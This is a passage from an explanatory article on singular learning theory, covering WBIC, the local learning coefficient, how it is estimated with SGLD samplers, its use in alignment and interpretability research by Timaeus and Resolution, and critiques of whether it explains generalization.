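This is zero at β = 0, because the prior integrates to one, and it is the free energy Fₙ at β = 1. Its derivative is E^β[nLₙ(w)], the average total loss under the posterior that uses the weakened likelihood. By the mean value theorem, Fₙ equals this average at some β* between 0 and 1. This β* is unique because the average loss falls as β rises.

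To locate β*, use the approximation

Fₙ(β) ≈ nβLₙ(w₀) + λ log(nβ)

whose derivative is nLₙ(w₀) + λ/β. This has to equal Fₙ itself, which is about nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n. The two agree when β = 1/log n, whatever the value of λ. Hence

WBIC = E^β[nLₙ(w)], with β = 1/log n

With a million data points, β is 0.072, so each point counts about a fourteenth as much as in the ordinary posterior. *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, a 2015 study, describes β* another way, as the value at which the weakened posterior is equally far from the prior and the ordinary posterior in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

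Watanabe proved that WBIC and Fₙ have the same leading terms, nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n, but they differ in smaller terms. According to Lau and colleagues, WBIC can have a random error of order √(λ log n). *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) compares expansions in which the average WBIC lacks the log log n term and is therefore too high when m is above 1.

### Regions that compete

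The free energy can also be computed region by region. Watanabe divides the prior into finitely many pieces, each covering one region of parameter space. The integral for the whole space is the sum of the regional integrals, and the largest one dominates. If wₖ is the best parameter in region k and λₖ is the learning coefficient there, then up to terms of order log log n

Fₙ ≈ minimum over k of [ nL(wₖ) + λₖ log n ]

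A region's posterior probability is proportional to the exponential of minus its free energy. It therefore depends on a tradeoff between accuracy, which is weighted in proportion to n, and λ, which is weighted in proportion only to log n.

Suppose that the best parameter in region A has an excess loss of 0.01 and λ = 1, while region B has no excess loss and λ = 5. The leading terms of the normalized free energy are 0.01n + log n for A and 5 log n for B. At n = 1,000 they are 16.9 and 34.5, so the posterior is almost entirely in A. At n = 10,000 they are 109.2 and 46.1, so it is almost entirely in B. The two are equal when 0.01n = 4 log n, near n = 3,200. Ignoring the smaller terms, the odds go from 100 to 1 for A to 100 to 1 for B as n increases by about 1,050.

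Watanabe calls such a jump a phase transition, and points out that the region with the smallest free energy need not predict best. In the example, the error on the next data point is about 0.01 + 1/n in A and 5/n in B, so B predicts better once n exceeds 400. The posterior stays in A until n is about 3,200 because the free energy adds up the errors on all the earlier points, and B's errors were larger at the start.

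### The local learning coefficient

Lau and colleagues, who first posted their paper in 2023 and published it in 2025, applied the regional λ to a single trained network. Let w* be a local minimum of L, and let V(ε) be the volume of parameters in a small ball around w* whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than ε. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ(w*) (−log ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c. The exponent λ(w*) is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. If m = 1, halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ(w*), so the LLC is the number of extra bits it takes to specify a parameter to half the tolerance in loss. The loss w₁² + w₂² has an LLC of 1 at the origin, and w₁²w₂⁴ has an LLC of ¼. A smooth, invertible change of parameters leaves the LLC the same, whereas it can change measures of flatness based on second derivatives.

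To estimate the LLC, Lau and colleagues apply WBIC near w*, subtract nLₙ(w*) and divide by log n:

λ̂(w*) = nβ ( E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w*) ), with β = 1/log n

E is the average over the weakened posterior near w*. With a million data points, nβ is about 72,000, so an average rise in loss of 0.001 gives an estimate of about 72.

They use a Gaussian prior centred on w* instead of a ball with a sharp edge, and draw the samples by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step follows the gradient of the loss on a small batch of data, adds a pull back towards w*, and adds Gaussian noise. A step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, which makes the method practical for large networks.

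There is no proof that the whole procedure works. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the Gaussian prior, with a suitable width, gives the same coefficient as the ball, but they leave the exact conditions open. Hitchcock and Hoogland add that the usual convergence proofs for SGLD require a limit on how fast the gradient grows. The loss of an ℓ-layer linear network is a polynomial of degree 2ℓ, so its gradient exceeds this limit when the network has two or more layers. Confidence in the estimates therefore depends on tests against known values.

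### Testing the estimates

Lau and colleagues compared their estimates with Aoyagi's formula for deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters and found close agreement, even when they obtained w* by ordinary training. But the formula gives the smallest LLC among the true parameters, so it is only a lower bound for a randomly generated one.

Hitchcock and Hoogland corrected this by constructing parameters whose exact LLC they could calculate. They built "special" parameters, which attain the minimum, for networks in four size classes, from about 100,000 to 100 million parameters. The largest networks had up to 40 layers and widths of up to 3,000. For "generic" parameters, which are usually less degenerate, the exact calculation takes so much computation that they stopped at networks with about 10,000 parameters. They used 100 learning problems, a million data points and batches of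 500. Each run took 50,000 steps, and they discarded the first 90%.

Hitchcock and Hoogland tested plain SGLD and four variants. Every sampler had an average relative error near zero at some step size, but many plain SGLD runs diverged at the step sizes where the average was right. Two variants that adapt the step size to each parameter, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, were accurate over a wider range and more often ranked networks in the correct order. Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSPropSGLD because its failures are easy to see. When the step size is too large, its estimates rise orders of magnitude above d/2, the largest possible value.

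The adaptive samplers did less well on small networks. Both consistently overestimated the LLC at generic parameters, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. Plain SGLD's estimates were accurate at generic parameters but too low at special ones. Hitchcock and Hoogland also tried the samplers on attention heads in a four-layer language model. RMSPropSGLD gave more consistent estimates than SGLD there, but there are no exact values to check them against.

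*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes measuring the local volume itself. This takes only a few samples, whereas SGLD needs many passes through the data to converge.

Deep linear networks are also an easy case in that their LLC is always half the codimension of the set of true parameters, or half the number of directions that lead out of it. For other networks, this is only an upper bound. In the two-tanh example, the codimension is 2, which would give λ = 1, but the true value is 2/3 because the loss rises only as the sixth power in one direction. Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark contains no degeneracy of this kind.

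## 2022 to 2026: use in AI alignment, and the dispute over it

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Daniel Murfet, then a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, was largely responsible for bringing singular learning theory to the field. In *Deep Learning Is Singular, and That's Good* (2022), Susan Wei, Murfet and four colleagues argued that degeneracy benefits deep networks because it lowers both the free energy and the prediction error of a Bayesian learner. A two-week summit on the theory and alignment followed in June 2023. In *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, Lin (2023) expected that understanding how knowledge forms inside a network would not solve alignment on its own, but that major progress probably depended on it.

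Timaeus, a research organization built around this idea, launched in October 2023 with four people and $145,000. By early 2025 it had eight people and about $2.5 million for the year. In June 2026 its team joined researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute in a new nonprofit called Sequent. Two weeks later they renamed it Resolution because a software verification startup was already using the first name. The new name refers both to a method of proof in logic and to the resolution of singularities.

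Only part of Resolution's programme rests on Watanabe's theory. At launch, Resolution listed five research areas, including learning theory, which covered singular learning theory and two other topics. The founders wrote that singular learning theory might show when to intervene in training, but not what behaviour to aim for. They gave no breakdown of staff or money by area. Resolution has since received a grant of $108 million from the funder Coefficient Giving, with another $52 million conditional on hiring and computing needs.

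### Watanabe's three problems

Watanabe has named three problems that singularities cause for alignment. The first is that parameters have no fixed meaning. An engineer can inspect the parameters of an identifiable model to find out why it gave an answer, because each parameter has one role, but inspecting the weights of a singular model cannot settle whether it learned what its designer intended. Merging all equivalent parameters into one point does not help, because the merged space generally has infinitely many dimensions around a singularity.

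The second problem is the choice of prior. If a single weight means nothing, nobody has prior knowledge about it to express. Jeffreys' prior, the usual neutral choice, loses the advantage in prediction. Watanabe advises treating the prior as part of the model and tuning it by cross-validation or the free energy.

The third problem is that learning can change abruptly, through phase transitions in the posterior, which makes it hard to tell whether learning has gone wrong. All three problems come from the layered structure that makes networks good at approximating functions, so designers cannot simply remove that structure.

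Timaeus responds to the first and third problems by studying the geometry around the trained weights, instead of reading the weights themselves, and by looking for the jumps.

### Stages in training

Jesse Hoogland and colleagues, in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025), tracked the LLC through the training of two small transformers, the type of network behind language models. The first was a language model with 3 million parameters, trained for 50,000 steps. It had two layers, each with eight attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text). The second had about 50,000 parameters and learned linear regression from examples in its input. Changes in the LLC divided the training of both into stages, some of which are not visible in the loss. In the language model, the stages coincided with learning patterns in the text, such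 as common word pairs and recurring phrases.

Watanabe's theorem, in its local form, predicts jumps in a Bayesian posterior as the sample size n grows. But Hoogland and colleagues tracked a single network over training steps, and no theorem converts a number of steps into a sample size. Timaeus found that the transitions seen during training need not be fast in terms of steps, so it began calling them developmental stages instead of phase transitions.

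Liam Carroll and colleagues (2025) examined the tradeoff between accuracy and λ more directly. According to Timaeus's summary, transformers trained on few regression tasks memorized them, and those trained on many learned a general method. Transformers trained on an intermediate number learned the general method first and then switched to memorizing. The LLC of the memorizing solution rose with the number of tasks, so the theory can explain why transformers trained on more tasks memorized late or not at all.

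*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended the free energy formula to reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. It replaced the loss with regret, the best achievable expected reward minus the expected reward of the current policy. It defined a posterior proportional to the prior times exp(−nGₙ(w)), where Gₙ is the regret estimated from n recorded episodes. If the policies are analytic in w, the model contains an optimal policy, and a condition on the variance holds, the LLC of the regret plays the same role as in Watanabe's formula.

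Their experiment used an agent looking for cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the rest. Early in training, the agent moved up and left at random. Later it headed for the top-left region and took the cheese if it was on the way, and finally it went straight to the cheese. At each transition, regret fell and the estimated LLC rose. The proof is about the posterior, but the agent learned by gradient steps. Elliott and colleagues call the link between the theory and stages in ordinary gradient training conjectural.

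### Susceptibilities

The LLC gives one number for a whole network. Garrett Baker and colleagues, in *Structural Inference* (2026), measured how each part of a network responds to each piece of data. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, set out the method. Freeze every weight outside one component C, such as an attention head, and let φ be the rise in loss as C's weights vary. Let ℓ be the loss on one token (a word or part of a word) in its context, and L the average loss. The susceptibility of C to that token is

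χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

with the covariance taken over a weakened posterior near the trained weights. Up to a constant factor, χ is the rate at which the average of φ changes when the token gets slightly more weight in the data.

For the 3-million-parameter model, this gives a table with a row for each of the 16 heads and a column for each token. Baker and colleagues found that the table's second principal component, one of its main patterns of variation, pairs recurring phrases with the induction circuit. The induction circuit is a group of heads that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Andrew Gordon and colleagues (2026) found that half of the susceptibility clusters in a 14-million-parameter model match features found by sparse autoencoders, a different technique, in a related 70-million-parameter model.

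The formula for the susceptibility χ is the linear response formula of statistical physics, which works for both regular and singular models and does not depend on Watanabe's theorem. Susceptibilities are therefore an empirical extension of the theory that uses the same posterior and sampling methods but not the λ log n law.

Researchers have applied the LLC and related methods, including susceptibilities, to language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores other models' answers. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (November 2026), Ji, Wang and Sun tested the LLC and the curvature of the loss, but not susceptibilities, against a circuit they had found independently. They studied how Pythia-1B, an open language model with 154 saved checkpoints, closes nested brackets. By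 switching off and altering components, they traced the task to 26 of the model's 144 components.

At the last checkpoint, removing components with higher LLC estimates tended to change the predictions more, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On natural text containing brackets, the correlation was only 0.16. During training, changes in a component's total curvature had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in its causal effect. But the correlation was still 0.50 when the component's own effect was replaced with the median effect of all components, so most of the agreement reflects a trend across the whole model.

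Their other measurements bear on whether the LLC estimate reflects singularities at this scale. As long as the perturbed weights left the predictions intact, the estimate was almost entirely a count of curved directions. The first correction beyond curvature was typically about 0.03% of the total. The count also kept growing as the posterior became sharper, whereas an estimate of a fixed λ should level off. The usual sampler, SGLD, moved weights by several times their typical size and changed the model's predictions. So the estimates carry some information about which components matter, but ordinary curvature can account for nearly all of it.

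### Choosing data to produce a structure

Wang and Murfet run susceptibilities in reverse. If a small change dh in the weighting of the data shifts the network's measured structure by dμ = χ dh, then

dh = χ⁺ dμ

gives the smallest reweighting that produces a desired shift, where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the susceptibility table.

In their first experiment they retrained the small language model while multiplying the loss on tokens tied to the induction circuit by 0, 1, 2 or 4, with four models for each setting. With a multiplier of 0, the induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With a multiplier of 4, they formed earlier, and the models often had three of them, compared with one or sometimes two at the normal weight. The achievement was using susceptibilities to identify the tokens. The direction of the result is unsurprising, since removing the loss on recurring phrases removes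 the training signal for learning them.

In the second experiment, transformers learned to classify strings of parentheses as well formed or not, from data that two rules fit perfectly. One rule checks proper nesting and the other only compares the numbers of opening and closing parentheses. By Watanabe's free energy formula, when two solutions have equal loss, the posterior favours the one with the lower λ. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for training strings that would raise the LLC of one solution but not the other.

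They trained 100 models on each version of the data and tested them on strings where the two rules disagree. A score near 1 means a model followed the nesting rule, and a score near 0 means it followed the counting rule. Models trained on the original data had a mean score of 0.310. Adding strings that were properly nested except for two extra closing parentheses lowered the mean to 0.004, and every model followed the counting rule. Adding strings with nearly equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses raised the mean to 0.497.

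The LLC measurements matched the prediction only in the first case, where the LLC rose for nesting and hardly changed for counting. In the second case, it should have risen for counting, but it fell for both solutions, and more for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a linear approximation. The first case can also be explained without the LLC, because a string that fails only by its count rewards counting directly. The argument also assumes that gradient descent finds the solutions the posterior favours, which Wang and Murfet describe as a hypothesis with some support, not a theorem.

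### Whether λ explains generalization

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Joar Skalse argues that the theory does not explain why neural networks predict well on new data. A polynomial with 500,000 coefficients fitted to 50,000 points should predict badly, he says, yet a network with 500,000 weights trained on 50,000 images of digits predicts well. Classical theory already explains why models succeed with unlimited data, so the puzzle is why networks succeed with little. Solving it requires knowing which functions a network's parameters tend to produce, and in his view the theory leaves this out.

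Skalse's example is a model of polynomials up to degree four with 15 parameters. The constant term is a single parameter, the coefficient of x is a product of two, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. The constant function 1 and x⁴ both fit the single data point (1, 1). Skalse holds that x⁴ has the lower λ, so the learner is biased toward the more complicated function.

That example does not work. With inputs spread over several values, K is comparable to a sum of squared errors in the five coefficients. The coefficients share no parameters, so their λ values add. Each contributes ½ whether its true value is 0 or 1, so λ is 5/2 for both functions. The multiplicity m is 11 for the constant and 7 for x⁴, which slightly favours the constant. His general point still holds, because other models do behave as he describes. In f(x) = (1 + b³)x⁴, for instance, λ is 1/6 when the true function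 is x⁴ and ½ when it is zero.

In the discussion under the post, Murfet agreed that such models exist, but answered that λ measures how hard it is to refine a solution within a given model, not how simple the function itself is. He added that the theory comes close to explaining how a model with too many parameters can predict well at all, but not why neural networks do so on natural data. Skalse accepted this distinction as a fair statement of his criticism.

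Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected that λ does depend on how parameters map to distributions, as well as on the truth and the prior, and that λ/n does describe Bayesian prediction error. In Skalse's digit example, a regular model of that size would have an error of d/(2n), or 5 units of log loss, if the formula applied at such a small n. Guessing at random among ten digits gives a log loss of only 2.3. An error of 0.1 would require a λ of about 5,000, compared with the regular model's 250,000. The theorem does not show that networks trained on natural images have a λ that small.

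### High dimensions and finite data

Dmitry Vaintrob accepts the theorem and the Bayesian setting, but doubts that real networks ever reach the large-n limit. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, he points out that the theorem holds the number of parameters fixed while n grows. In a network with very many parameters, n could have to be exponentially large before the formula is guaranteed to be accurate. The singularity must also be exact, and almost any small mismatch between the model and the truth removes it.

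A loss with one parameter illustrates the second point. If K = w⁴, then λ = ¼. Adding 0.01w² raises λ to ½, the regular value. But the added term matters only when w² is below about 0.01, and the posterior does not become that narrow until n is around 10,000. With less data, the model behaves as if λ were ¼. An approximate singularity can therefore be a good guide to the model's behavior over a wide range of n, provided the added terms are much smaller than the rest.

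Vaintrob claims that realistic networks have no such separation. He considers factoring a weight matrix into two smaller ones, a common way to adapt language models with limited compute. Here the theory requires some of the matrix's singular values to be exactly zero and the others clearly above zero. In trained networks, most of them instead decline smoothly, roughly as i^(−0.3) to i^(−0.5) for the i-th value. He reports that treating the small ones as zero gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy. His other example is a network that learns modular addition. In that network, an approximation from physics that tracks the distribution of the neurons predicts the free energy correctly, and no single singularity controls it.

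There seems to be no published reply to Vaintrob. In 2023 Murfet had answered a similar point from Skalse by saying that experiments must decide whether the large-n formula is good enough. He said it worked surprisingly well at fairly small n in a toy model, and left the question open for large language models. The accurate LLC estimates in deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters do not settle that question, because the redundancy in those networks is exact by construction. The results of Ji and colleagues give Vaintrob some support. They found no gap in the curvatures of Pythia-1B's components, which is why their count never levelled off.

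Vaintrob admires much of Timaeus's experimental work, including its work on susceptibilities. But he objects to people treating it as confirmation of singular learning theory, because he thinks it relies only on the general link between Bayesian learning and thermodynamics.

### Gradient descent and the posterior

Watanabe's theorem is about averages over a posterior, but practical training produces a single network by following noisy gradients. *Math for AI safety* (2026) says the theory applies exactly to Bayesian learning but not directly to gradient descent. Skalse does not count this against the theory because he thinks gradient descent is similar to Bayesian sampling in practice. Murfet considers the gap more serious.

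Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies an idealized version of training:

dX = −β∇V(X) dt + √2 dB

Here X is the parameter, V is the loss on a fixed dataset, B is random motion of equal strength in all directions, and 1/β is the learning rate. Larsson assumes that V is analytic and never negative, and that training has already reached zero loss. As β grows, the parameter can only move along the set where V = 0. Larsson divides this set into pieces by their local λ and m. He proves that the energy form, a mathematical object that determines the random motion, converges to a limit on each piece after rescaling. The limiting motion stays on a piece until it reaches one with a smaller λ, or with the same λ and a larger m, and it cannot go back.

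In the heuristic picture for the crossing lines, V = a²b², the parameter drifts along one axis towards the origin, with a pull that grows as 1/distance, and stops there. For V = a²b⁴, a parameter that starts on the line a = 0, where λ = ½, moves to the line b = 0, where λ = ¼, and stays on it.

This is a candidate for the limiting behaviour of training. Larsson does not prove that the actual process converges to it, or join the motions on different pieces into one process. His method also does not cover noise that varies with position and direction, as it does in real gradient descent, and networks with ReLU units, a common type, do not have an analytic loss. The idealized equation is also closer to Bayesian sampling than ordinary training is, since in equilibrium its solutions visit parameters in proportion to exp(−βV). *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells* (2026) studies a related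 problem, how long such a process takes to cross a barrier between separate low-loss regions.

Even if training favours a small λ, one still has to show that a small λ helps a single trained network used without Bayesian averaging. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, prove two inequalities about this. The first is that the number of directions with positive curvature at any local minimum of the expected loss is at most 2λ, and it requires only an analytic loss on bounded data.

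The second also requires that the model contain the best possible predictor. Near a parameter w₀ that attains it, the number of functions needed to approximate every nearby loss function to within τ is at most

(1 + C/(τ − ρ))^(2λ)

for every τ above some ρ > 0, where C is a constant. Standard results turn such a count into a limit on the gap between training and test error. The number of parameters does not appear explicitly in the bound, but the bound says nothing about precision finer than ρ, and it helps only if training ends near such a w₀.

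Together, the November and August results do not yet explain why gradient descent generalizes. Muta and Imaizumi use the λ of the expected loss over all possible data, while the motion in Larsson's result depends on the λ of the loss on one fixed dataset. Larsson says that connecting the two rigorously is an open problem.
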